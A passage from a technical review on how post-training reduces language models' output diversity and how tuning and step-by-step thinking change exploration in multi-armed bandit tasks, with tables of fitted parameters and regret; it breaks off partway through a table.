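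West and Potts found a similar preference among people judging four-line poems. The judges compared poems by a base model and two tuned versions of it on four topics, rating originality, pleasantness and overall preference separately. They rated the base model's poem most original on all four topics but most pleasant on none. Overall preference correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Four topics is a small sample, but if ratings like these were used for training, they would do little to reward originality.

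One older result contradicts the formula. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a summarising model with four penalties, from τ = 0.01 to τ = 1. Their models became less varied as the penalty rose, and generally worse at the task, even though a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to its more varied starting point. The formula describes a perfectly optimised model, and real training may stop well short of that or fail in other ways. Developers therefore can't count on a higher τ to preserve variety.

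### Which stage loses the most?

Kirk and colleagues were also among the first to compare tuning stages carefully. They took a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters that had learned to summarise Reddit posts from examples, then trained it further by reinforcement learning from human feedback. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries at temperature 1. The further training made summaries of the same post much more alike in wording and meaning. In their experiments with a 6.7-billion-parameter model from another family, OPT, the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.45 to 0.06.

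The difference in variety was much smaller between summaries of different posts. Kirk and colleagues also saw no meaningful difference in models trained to follow general instructions, though they suspected this was because their measures suit short texts. The comparison began with a model that had already learned from examples, so it couldn't show how much that earlier stage had reduced variety.

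Newer studies start from the base model and attribute much of the loss of variety to instruction tuning rather than preference tuning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through each training stage. The Think version reasons in writing before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt at temperature 0.6, across 15 tasks ranging from summarising to fiction, and discarded any written reasoning. Zhang, Yu and colleagues ran a similar test on poems with Tulu's 70-billion-parameter models.

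Both groups measured variety by turning each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaging the distances between responses to the same prompt. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety.

| Model | Instruction tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
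| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Tulu, poems | −54 | −22 | not included | 24% |

Instruction tuning accounts for the largest share of the lost variety in every row. Preference tuning looks more destructive when its effect is measured against the variety left when it started. In the Tulu poems, instruction tuning and preference tuning each removed about half of the remaining variety, but in Olmo 3 Think, preference tuning removed only about a tenth.

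The typicality argument can't explain the first column, because instruction tuning involves no preference ratings. A model tuned this way becomes about as varied as its examples. The examples for Olmo 3 Think were about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models. Instruction tuning for Olmo 3 Instruct started from that model and used examples from a wider range of sources, which raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's.

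Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data matter more than the method. That is plausible, but the number of sources may not fully explain the result, because the two sets of examples also differ in other ways, such as whether they include written reasoning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* supports the broader point about the importance of data. In its experiments, some models started out more varied than the target data, and instruction tuning could raise or lower a model's variety to bring it closer to the target.

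The length of training also matters. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares light, moderate and excessive instruction tuning. The average entropy of the next token fell from 0.281 to 0.184 and then to 0.024, at which point the model put nearly all its probability on a single token at each step. Between moderate and excessive tuning, the share of mathematics problems it solved in one attempt barely rose, from 15.2% to 15.8%, while the benefit of several attempts shrank from 15.3 to 11.2 percentage points. But between light and moderate tuning, that benefit grew even though entropy fell, so lower token entropy doesn't always mean less useful variety.

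Preference tuning also seems to narrow outputs gradually. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the entropy of responses fell throughout training.

Studies disagree about whether the last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, reduces variety further. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) measured variety in OLMo-2-7B, an older relative of Olmo 3. Its measure is how unpredictable a tenth response to a prompt is to a separate base model that has been given the first nine, multiplied by how plausible the responses are individually, so that gibberish doesn't count as variety. The score fell at every stage, including reinforcement learning, where Olmo 3 Think had shown a slight recovery. Think may have recovered because it had so little variety left to lose. Its reinforcement learning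 also had no KL penalty tying it to the narrowed model. Models that go straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning keep far more variety, as the later discussion of reasoning training explains.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether instruction tuning, direct preference optimisation or the reward-based step causes the loss of variety, partly because they measured different things. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes the spread of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its finished responses, and finds that instruction tuning and reward-based tuning affect the two differently. Even two measures of finished responses can move in opposite directions. In Karouzos and colleagues' fiction task, variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

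### How much of the lost variety was worth keeping?

A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong, and there can be many wrong answers to the same question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Olmo 3's base model was right 56% of the time and the Think model 93%. Removing wrong answers makes the remaining ones more alike without any loss to the user.

Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing by measuring variety among correct answers only. On a test of following precise formatting instructions, 83% of the drop remained, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two sets of programming problems. Most of the lost variety in code had therefore come from programs that didn't work. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* also notes that narrowing can help in code, because tuned models produce efficient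 programs more often.

It is harder to judge whether tuning helps with fiction. The base model's 16 stories per prompt were about as varied as seven completely different stories, while the tuned models' stories were about as varied as two or three. Yet an AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time. A tuned model is therefore better for a reader who wants one good story, but may not be for someone who wants 16 ideas.

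The measures can also overstate how varied base models are. In a check of Khoriaty and colleagues' score on artificial examples, the stronger of two readers gave 0.29 to a set of scrambled responses of several kinds and 0.19 to a coherent set. The score's plausibility term is meant to prevent this, but if a base model often rambles, some of its measured variety may still be nonsense.

Even where accuracy improves, narrowing reduces the benefit of sampling many answers and taking the most common one. With 16 answers, this method raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4, mostly because Think was already right so often, but also because its answers were nearly identical. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the method made every model less accurate, since more samples mostly repeat the same mistake when a model's most likely answer is wrong.

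### Is the variety gone or only hidden?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose verbalized sampling to try to restore variety without further training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. They reason that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any request. If the request is for a single joke, that response is one particular joke, but if the request is for a distribution, it should resemble the spread the model learned from text.

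In the Tulu test, the variety of poems was 45.4% for the base model and 10.8% after preference tuning. Verbalized sampling raised it to about 30%, recovering a little over half of what tuning had removed. In a more direct test, models asked to name one US state at a time kept returning California and Texas. But when Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for states with probabilities, it gave figures close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text, which is good evidence that tuning had not erased the original frequencies.

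Asking for probabilities may add little variety beyond what asking for a list provides. Human judges in the same paper rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4. Jokes requested one at a time scored 1.83, a plain list of jokes 2.93 and a list with probabilities 3.01. For poems the probabilities helped more, with scores of 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds verbalized sampling no better than asking for many answers. On questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o's first hundred answers covered 93% of the valid ones when the user's message contained a plain request for a list, and 78% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Most of that gap came from where the request was placed. When the plain request was in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), as the verbalized sampling request was, coverage was only 76%.

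Variety within a list also differs from randomness. When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers at once instead of one at a time, the tuned models' numbers became much more evenly spread, and at 70 billion parameters all three Tulu versions were closer to uniform than the base model. But the tuned models achieved this by almost always avoiding numbers they had already written, rather than by drawing each number at random. The most common number of repeats in their sequences was zero, whereas ten truly random draws from eleven numbers typically contain about three repeats and have none only about once in 650 sequences.

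Changing the sampling settings works less well. If tuning only raised the base model's probabilities to a power, a higher temperature would undo it exactly for one-token answers such as a single number. West and Potts tried this with the 8-billion-parameter models, raising each tuned model's temperature until its next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The tuned models' numbers were still less uniform than the base model's, and much of the extra randomness went into tokens that weren't valid answers. So tuning had changed the shape of the distribution as well as sharpening it.

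Turning off thinking doesn't restore variety either. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip their reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section before the answer. Accuracy fell by up to 32 points on the verifiable tasks, but the answers were as alike as before, apart from small increases in fiction and instruction-following. Because the weights stayed the same, this comparison shows that the narrowing does not depend on writing out reasoning first. (The models had not learned to answer this way, so it is a somewhat unnatural test.)

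*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that changing the sampling or the prompt did not fix the lack of variety in book reviews and code. *Inducing Sustained Creativity LLM* is more optimistic. It argues that models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 still contain plenty of unconventional knowledge that ordinary sampling fails to reach, and it proposes a new sampling method that steers the text towards less common ideas.

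Most of this evidence fits together if tuning changes a model's default answer without erasing the alternatives. Temperature and thinking settings don't reverse the change because it is in the weights, but a different question can still bring out the alternatives. For an agent, the default matters most because each round of a bandit task normally asks for one choice, and tuned models show the least variety when asked for a single answer.

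### What lower entropy means for choices

Suppose a model follows the choice rule exactly and tuning only raises its probabilities to the power of 3. The tuning then acts like a lower sampling temperature, tripling β and leaving φ and ρ unchanged. The model picks its less favoured machines less often, so it explores less at random. If the probabilities of picking three machines were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before tuning, the share of picks going to the second and third would fall from 50% to 22%.

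The same change can make a model more likely to try an unfamiliar machine. If the base model chooses that machine 60% of the time because of its uncertainty bonus, the tuned model chooses it 77% of the time. If the base model chooses it 40% of the time, the tuned model chooses it 23% of the time. Lower entropy therefore predicts less random exploration, but it doesn't predict directed exploration, which depends on φ.

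A low-entropy model also won't always have a high fitted β. For example, a model that always picks the machine labelled "2" has low entropy but ignores payoffs. Restoring randomness isn't enough to make a model explore well. Krishnamurthy and colleagues drew GPT-4's choices from its stated probabilities, and it still explored poorly.

Tuning can also change how a model responds to its own results. In West and Potts' rock-paper-scissors games, every tuned version became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, while the base models showed no consistent pattern. Simple sharpening would not produce this difference, and average entropy would not reveal it. A similar shift in a bandit task could make a model stick with a machine after a single good payoff.

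## Do instruction-tuned models explore less than base models in repeated choices?

There seems to be no published study that gives a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same bandit task and fits β and φ to their choices. Such a study could test whether tuning only sharpens a model's choices, in which case the tuned version would explore less at random. Most bandit studies don't include base models. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) ran its main experiments on four chat- or instruction-tuned models. The closest comparison is between one pair of Llama 2 models in a 2024 benchmark, where the tuned version explored more.

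### GPT-3 in the horizon task

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, tested GPT-3 at temperature 0 on a written version of the horizon task, in which one or six free choices follow four forced ones. GPT-3 did better than people overall, with an average regret of 2.72 per choice, compared with 3.24 for people.

GPT-3 did so without directed exploration. The longer game had no distinguishable effect on how often it chose the less familiar machine (the fitted effect was −0.15, with an uncertainty of 0.27). Its choices followed the payoffs only loosely, which Binz and Schulz count as a rudimentary form of random exploration. They were no looser in long games than in short ones, so the number of choices remaining seemed not to affect how GPT-3 explored.

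A player can ignore the horizon and still beat people because the four forced choices reveal payoffs before the first free choice. Choosing the option with the higher average payoff from the start already works well, and GPT-3's regret on the first choice of a long game was much lower than people's. People improved more during the game and finished slightly ahead, but the difference was not significant.

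GPT-3 also tended to choose whichever machine it had seen more often, even without a good reason. This is the opposite of directed exploration. Binz and Schulz attribute the tendency partly to training on text, where a phrase that has just appeared is likely to appear again.

These results may not belong on the base-model side of the comparison. The paper calls the model "Davinci", and by June 2022 OpenAI also offered an instruction-tuned model under that name.

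### One matched pair

In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) ran seven psychology experiments on 35 language models, including Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and its chat version. For the horizon task, they used the same kind of prompt as Binz and Schulz. It describes a casino with machines J and F, lists the four payoffs, states the goal of earning as much as possible in the remaining rounds and asks which machine to choose. The prompt ends by starting the answer with the word "Machine", which suits a base model because it only has to supply a letter. Each model played 100 simulated games at temperature 0.

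Nearly all the models earned more than people while exploring less. The Llama 2 chat model was the exception on exploration, scoring higher than people on random exploration. Coda-Forno and colleagues describe its random exploration as markedly different from the base model's, although the two performed about equally well across the tasks. They plot the scores without listing them, so the size of the difference is hard to state.

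This looks like the reverse of what the loss of variety predicts, but the two findings are compatible, because the horizon task scores only the *change* between short and long games. Suppose a base model picks the worse-looking machine in 30% of short games and 30% of long ones, while its chat version does so in 5% of short games and 20% of long ones. The chat version is less erratic in both, yet it is the only one with any random exploration by this measure. (CogBench uses a regression coefficient instead of a simple difference, but the logic is the same.)

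Both models ran at temperature 0, so neither drew its choices at random. The chat model's "random" exploration must therefore have been a fixed response to the prompt, with choices that depended less on payoffs when the horizon was longer. That might be a strategy, or it might be confusion caused by slightly different wording.

One pair of models is weak evidence, and this pair can't separate the effects of instruction tuning and preference tuning, because the chat model had both. CogBench covered more pairs, including smaller Llama 2 models. For the Falcon and MPT families, it included versions that were instruction-tuned without reinforcement learning from human feedback. But its reported regressions cover overall performance, planning, confidence and risk-taking, and none tests whether tuning affects exploration.

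### Predicting people is a different skill from playing

The largest matched comparison in repeated games tested how well models predict people's decisions. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their tuned versions on 10,050 decisions by people who were bargaining, negotiating, buying from a possibly dishonest seller or playing games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model read the game so far and gave a probability for the person's next move. The base model's predictions correlated better with what people did in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

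The tuned models did better in the first round, before there was any history, and they beat the base models about four to one on games with only one round. In those games, their predictions were closer to the game-theoretic solution, which also describes people fairly well there. So base models seem better at using a person's history to predict what that person will do, while tuned models lean towards predicting the move a sensible player should make.

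We can't infer from either tendency how the models would play, since a model that predicts choices well may not play well. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 and Centaur, a language model trained further on human choices from 160 experiments. In one task, one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama did. But when the models played for themselves, Centaur adapted less well to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the machine that had initially been better until the end.

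A model can predict people's choices well without exploring as they do. One that only repeats the previous choice will predict most of a competent player's moves, but it will never switch when it plays the game itself. Similarly, on the horizon task, which was part of its training, Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a purpose-built psychological model, but its own choices did not change with the horizon as people's do.

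Namazova and colleagues call the Llama models "base" in their main text but identify them as the Instruct versions in the supplement. Their results therefore compare a tuned assistant with a model trained to imitate people, and can't show how a base model differs from a tuned one.

### Why a base model's choices are hard to interpret

A bandit prompt is mostly a list of earlier choices, and a base model continues the list. If the list is A, A, B, A, the model is likely to choose A next, regardless of the rewards A has given. Each new choice is added to the list, so the model can end up repeating its own earlier choices.

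An extreme case shows how this could affect a comparison. A model that ignores payoffs could try each of two arms once and then pick arms in proportion to how often they appear in the record. Its choices would stay varied, but it would not learn which arm is better. Over a long game, the best arm's share of the choices would be equally likely to end up anywhere from 0% to 100%, so in about one run in five the model would choose it less than 20% of the time.

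Suppose tuning sharpens this habit by raising the probabilities to the power of 3 and rescaling them to sum to 1. After three choices of A and one of B, the chance of picking A goes from 75% to 96%. Each choice of the leading arm makes the next one more likely, until the model settles on one arm for good, and half the time it will be the wrong one. A researcher counting suffix failures would conclude that tuning had destroyed the model's exploration, even though neither version was exploring in any useful sense. Real models do respond to payoffs, but they also tend to repeat frequent actions, and the discussion of reinforcement learning returns to this tendency with Gemma 2.

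The prompt format is another obstacle. Shapira and colleagues ended their prompts with a fragment of structured data that lacked only the decision. When they used ordinary language instead, the base models assigned so little probability to the valid moves that the results were unusable. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' bandit prompts split the instructions between a system message and a user message, and some also asked for reasoning. A base model might respond to such a prompt by inventing several more rounds.

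Researchers can avoid this by taking the probabilities of the valid answers and rescaling them to sum to one. But if a base model gives A 4%, B 2% and all other text 94%, the rescaled probabilities of 67% and 33% may have little to do with the machines. Shapira and colleagues therefore dropped any pair in which either model gave the valid moves less than 80% of the total probability on average. They also tested both versions with the same plain prompt and then with the tuned model's chat format. The base models still won about five to one each time. A bandit study would need the same checks.

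Even with a good format, variability alone is weak evidence of exploration. In West and Potts' games of rock-paper-scissors, the base Llama models typically gave their most likely move a probability of around 50%, and were never as predictable as the tuned versions sometimes were. Unpredictability is the aim in that game, but it lowers reward in a bandit task, where a base model that chose erratically throughout would get a low β and appear to explore a lot.

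Comparing unrelated models doesn't avoid these problems. In *TextBandit*, Lim, Damerla and colleagues (2025) report that Qwen3-4B chose the best arm 89.2% of the time, compared with 31.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 25.4% for Phi-2. The paper doesn't make clear which models are base models, and its numbers are odd. It reports that Qwen3-4B won 11,150 tokens in 12,500 choices, but always choosing the best arm, which was meant to yield a token 65% of the time, would win only about 8,125.

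### How tuned models behave

There is much more evidence about tuned models on their own. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' button task, nearly every setup with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or a chat version of Llama 2 failed: the model either abandoned the best button early in some runs or never settled on one. Their GPT-4 results at temperature 0, with ten runs per prompt, show how much it took to get one success:

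| Prompt | Runs that abandoned the best button by halfway | Rounds spent on the button with the best average so far |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 52% |
| Plain, with step-by-step reasoning | 5 | 78% |
| Plain, with a summary of each button's results | 6 | 99% |
| Plain, with a hint to explore | 7 | 59% |
| Reasoning, summary and hint together | 3 | 93% |
| The same, with a second reminder to reason | 0 | 69% |

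In the row with the summary, GPT-4 was given each button's average and didn't have to calculate it. It almost always pressed the button with the highest average, much as the greedy rule does, so it explored very little.

Newer models can do much better. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested three instruction-tuned models on an easy ten-round task with three arms that always gave 75, 50 and 25 points. The ideal player tries each arm once and then sticks with the best. Trying the two worse arms loses 25 and 50 points out of a maximum possible loss of 500, so the ideal regret is 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is exactly what UCB scored.

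When the arms had random strings for names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also scored 0.15, whether the prompt described a bandit, a farmer choosing fields or a shop recommending clothes. Qwen3-32B scored 0.15 or 0.16. OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct scored 0.29 in the bandit setting and 0.47 in the other two. In the farmer setting, it tried an average of only 1.4 of the three fields. Gemini had no limit on thinking, while the other two models were limited to 150 tokens, so the gap between them can't be attributed to tuning.

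Austin and colleagues then changed only the names. In one version, they called the arms "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward", either truthfully or with the top and bottom names swapped. These are the regrets when the prompt described a bandit problem, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Random strings | Truthful names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
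| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

Qwen explored properly when the arms' names were meaningless. When the names were truthful, it chose the best arm immediately and never tried another. This looks optimal only if the names stay truthful. In the clothing task with swapped names, OLMo recommended the worst item in every round of every run. Swapped names mostly did not mislead Gemini, but it did badly, with a regret of 0.56, when the names were actual garments and those that suited the weather gave the lowest rewards.

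The sign of the payoffs also mattered. When the fields had negative payoffs (−25, −50 and −75), OLMo's regret in the farming task with random names fell from 0.47 to 0.14, although the differences between fields were the same. A greedy player who assumes that an untried field is worth about zero would behave this way, staying with any field that has a positive payoff and leaving any that has a negative one.

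Austin and colleagues trace these effects to associations the models learned in pretraining. That is plausible, but they tested no base models. Tuning also trains a model to treat what the prompt says as true, so a tuned model may take an arm's name, such as "Highest Reward", as information from the user. If tuning strengthens the effect of names, a base model could seem to explore more than its tuned version only because the names affect it less.

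### Greedy, or doing as it is told?

Tuned models often stop exploring too early. One explanation is that tuning makes them greedy. Another is that it makes them follow instructions closely, and most bandit prompts tell them to earn as much as possible without mentioning the need to explore.

Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, tested how prompt wording affected GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two early Gemini models. Both prompts told the model to maximise total reward, one by "pulling the arm" with the highest chance of success and the other by "finding out which arm" had it. With the first wording, models often committed early to a poor arm. The second clearly reduced regret, and GPT-4 did best, although it still struggled when the two best arms were close.

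OLMo responded even more strongly to a direct instruction. In the farming task with random names, Austin and colleagues warned the model that names could mislead and told it to make sure to explore. It went from trying 1.4 fields to trying all three, and its loss fell from 237.5 points to 77.5, almost the minimum of 75. OLMo was evidently able to explore well but had not been doing so. The warning alone had little effect.

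The same instruction made Gemini slightly worse, raising its loss in that task from 75 points to 87.5. The loss rose because Gemini sometimes went back to a worse field after it had seen all three, when there was nothing left to learn. A model exploring in order to learn would have stopped by then, so Gemini seems to have been following the instruction instead.

Obedience can't fully explain this. A hint to explore did nothing for GPT-4 until Krishnamurthy and colleagues combined it with a summary and step-by-step reasoning. Maximising reward over many rounds already requires exploration, so a model that inferred this from the goal would not need the hint. These models seem to follow the wording of the request, and the most obvious reading of "maximise your reward" is to pick whatever looks best now.

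The two explanations predict different results when a tuned model is compared with its base model. If tuning makes models greedy, the tuned model should explore less however the prompt is worded. If tuning makes models follow the wording more closely, changing the prompt should affect the tuned model more than the base model, reducing exploration in some cases and increasing it in others. The Llama 2 pair fits the second prediction better, since the chat model responded strongly to being told that it had six rounds left instead of one.

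## Does thinking before choosing change the fitted parameters?

Letting a tuned model reason before it chooses may also get it to explore, even without a hint in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured how thinking changed the fitted parameters in three families of commercial models. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-flash and DeepSeek-V3 have no built-in thinking, so the researchers gave each of them two prompts that differed only in the last line. One told the model to answer with a number and not explain, and the other let it think out loud first (a form of chain-of-thought prompting). For o3-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash, which have built-in thinking, they kept the prompt the same and changed only the thinking setting, from low to high effort for o3-mini and from a zero budget to a larger one for Gemini. DeepSeek-R1 always thinks, so it has only one condition.

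The tasks were the two described earlier, a short game with ten rounds on two machines and a long game with 300 rounds on four machines whose rewards drifted. Before each choice, the model received a list of its earlier choices and rewards. People played the short game online for a flat $1.50. The players of the long game were all men, mostly students, and received a fixed payment plus 5 cents for every 100 points.

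### Two machines, ten rounds

| Player | β | φ | ρ | Regret after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | −0.26 | 0.59 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, chain of thought | 0.29 | 0.11 | −0.10 | 12.7 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 0.26 | −0.11 | 1.10 | 11.0 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, chain of thought | 0.30 | 1.67 | 1.94 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.27 | −0.22 | 0.52 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, chain of thought | 0.32 | 2.55 | 2.02 | 16.6 |
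| o3-mini, low effort | 0.38 | 1.20 | 3.91 | 11.9 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0.42 | 2.56 | 4.64 | 14.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, no thinking | 0.15 | 0.36 | 2.41 | 19.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, thinking | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.24 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.59 | 3.61 | 4.72 | 14.0 |
| People | 0.44 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 11.3 |

In all five models that played both with and without extra thinking, thinking raised both β and φ. Their choices became less random and shifted toward the less familiar machine. The rise in φ was largest for V3 and smallest for GPT-4o-mini, whose φ ended up close to zero. The rise is least certain for Gemini-2.5-flash, whose φ with thinking has a standard deviation of 0.35. Because φ can be misleading when β is tiny, the product βφ is a useful check. It also rose in all five models, going from −0.06 to 0.81 for V3.

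Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking makes models explore more like people. Gemini-2.5-flash fits that conclusion well, since it ended up near the human values of both β and φ. But φ is more than twice the human value for V3 with chain of thought and o3-mini at high effort, and more than three times the human value for R1. The researchers also told every model at the start of the prompt that it was "a real human agent". A model that thinks first has more opportunity to act out that role, so some of the resemblance to people could be imitation.

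The earlier example of two arms gives a sense of how large these differences are. Arm A has a mean of 5 and an uncertainty of 1, and arm B has a mean of 4 and an uncertainty of 3. With ρ left out, the choice rule reduces to

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[1 − 2φ]))

because A leads by one point on average payoff and B leads by two points on uncertainty. People would choose A about 38% of the time, V3 without thinking 59% and R1 only 2%.

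R1 can't favor the more uncertain machine that strongly in every round, because it picked the machine with the best average so far in 94% of rounds. In a ten-round game, a gap in uncertainty like the one between A and B appears only around the last choice, when a player has pulled one machine once and the other in all the other rounds. By then there is nothing to gain from learning about B. If A was the previous choice, including R1's large ρ also raises its chance of choosing A from 2% to 29%.

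The uncertainty bonus matters most in round two. The machine the player has just tried has an uncertainty of about 3, while the other still has its starting value of 10. With R1's φ, this gap gives the untried machine an advantage of about 25 points, which R1's ρ reduces by about 5. By these numbers, R1 would be more likely to switch than to stay unless the first machine's estimated average is above 20, which happens in fewer than 2% of games. People would be more likely to switch in about 75% of games, and V3 in about 41%.

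### Why more exploration did not pay over ten rounds

V3 ended with a regret of 10.9 without thinking and 16.6 with chain of thought, while R1 ended with 14.0. Thinking also increased regret for Gemini-2.0-flash and o3-mini. It slightly reduced regret for GPT-4o-mini, and the only other model it helped was Gemini-2.5-flash, which had done worst without thinking.

The regret from trying both machines explains most of this. Each machine's average comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, so the better machine beats the worse one by 11.3 points on average. Trying both means choosing the worse machine at least once, which leads to an average regret of at least 11.3. V3's average regret of 10.9 therefore suggests that in some games it tried only one machine.

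That can be a good decision. Suppose the first pull gives 12 points. The ideal learner now estimates that machine's average at 10.9 and the other's still at zero, with a 15% chance that the other is better. Trying the other machine means giving up an expected 10.9 points in that round. The player might discover a better machine and use it for the remaining eight rounds, but averaged over all the possibilities, that adds at most 0.8 points per round, or 6.4 in total, so the player should stay with the first machine.

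With 300 rounds, the same 0.8 points per round would add up to as much as 238 points, easily enough to justify the exploration. When Zhang and colleagues extended the two-armed game to 300 rounds, thinking again raised directed exploration and reduced random exploration, but this time the models in their strongest thinking modes did about as well as UCB. Exploring lowers scores in the short game mostly because the models have little time to use what they learn.

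An ideal player would consider how few rounds are left, and all the models were told that the game had ten. In one transcript, Gemini-2.0-flash had received −8 and −6 from machine 1, and −8, 0 and −9 from machine 2. It calculated that machine 2 had the better average, noted that the sample was small, and chose machine 1 because it had played that machine less. This is directed exploration, but Gemini did not mention the number of rounds remaining.

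### Four machines that drift

In the longer task, thinking had a much larger effect on reward:

| Model | φ, no or low thinking | φ, more thinking | Regret, no or low thinking | Regret, more thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −8.0 | −10.5 | 3,599 | 2,473 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | −6.1 | −2.8 | 3,686 | 1,504 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −4.4 | −3.5 | 3,089 | 1,678 |
| o3-mini | −6.6 | −4.2 | 3,064 | 1,804 |
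| Gemini-2.5-flash | −4.2 | −2.9 | 2,551 | 1,551 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | −2.5 | – | 1,532 |

People had a φ of 0.9 and a regret of 1,509, and UCB had a regret of 2,308. R1's regret was about half that of V3 without thinking and about the same as people's. With only 15 games per condition, the models' standard errors range from about 170 to 430 points, so the ranking among the best players is unreliable. But the gap between thinking and not thinking is too large and consistent to be chance.

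β did not rise as consistently as it had with two machines. It fell from 0.137 to 0.092 in V3 and from 0.094 to 0.044 in GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's φ also became more negative, which would normally mean a stronger aversion to uncertain machines. But because β halved, βφ moved closer to zero, from −0.75 to −0.46. By that measure, thinking weakened the apparent avoidance of uncertainty in every model.

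R1 can match people even though its φ is −2.5 and theirs is positive. A negative φ here partly reflects a failure to allow for drift, as UCB's value of −10 shows. How negative φ is also matters. When a player has ignored a machine for so long that the ideal estimate of its average has returned to 50, its uncertainty is about 7 points higher than that of a machine the player uses every round. With R1's fitted values, the neglected machine becomes as attractive as the current one once the current one's estimated average falls to about 35. With V3's, the current machine has to fall to about 19, so V3 stays on a declining machine for far longer. People reach that point at about 51, so they leave as soon as their machine looks merely average.

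A player can score well in this task by tracking payoffs accurately, without directed exploration of uncertain machines, although such exploration seems to help. Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, trained small neural networks on drifting four-armed bandits, and the best of them matched human performance. A follow-up, *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity*, found no evidence of directed exploration in low-capacity networks. Higher-capacity networks did show directed exploration, explored less at random, and earned more.

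The models still timed their exploration differently from people. People chose the machine with the best average at a fairly steady rate. The language models' rate swung widely and usually peaked around round 50, as UCB's did. Zhang and colleagues interpret the peak as a sign that players commit too early because they assume payoffs are fixed, and adjust only after a lot of evidence that they aren't. The prompt may have encouraged that assumption, because it described the rewards as uncertain "over time" but didn't explain that the averages would change.

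### A study that found no shift in exploration

By contrast, *Thinking Under Uncertainty* (Xiong et al., 2026) found that thinking made choices follow value more sharply and reduced noise in ten open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Thinking did not shift the models towards UCB-like exploration or strengthen Thompson-like exploration.

The two studies agree about value and noise, at least for simple bandits, since β rose in all five of Zhang and colleagues' two-armed pairs. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2026) tested exploring and exploiting separately and also found reasoning models most promising for exploiting. Part of the reason may be that models that think out loud often write down each machine's average, which should remove some errors in the values they learn. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) points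 out that such errors can make choices look random even if the player chooses consistently based on the values it has learned.

The studies disagree about uncertainty, possibly because they define an uncertainty bonus differently. Zhang and colleagues' data allow a partial check of this explanation through the probit model. Tomov and colleagues explain that this model becomes pure UCB when w₃ (the weight on value divided by total uncertainty) is zero and pure Thompson sampling when w₂ (the weight on relative uncertainty) is zero. This makes w₂ a natural measure of "UCB-like" exploration and w₃ a natural measure of "Thompson-like" exploration.

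| Model | w₂, no or low thinking | w₂, more thinking | w₃, no or low thinking | w₃, more thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.03 | 0.03 | −0.18 | −0.17 |
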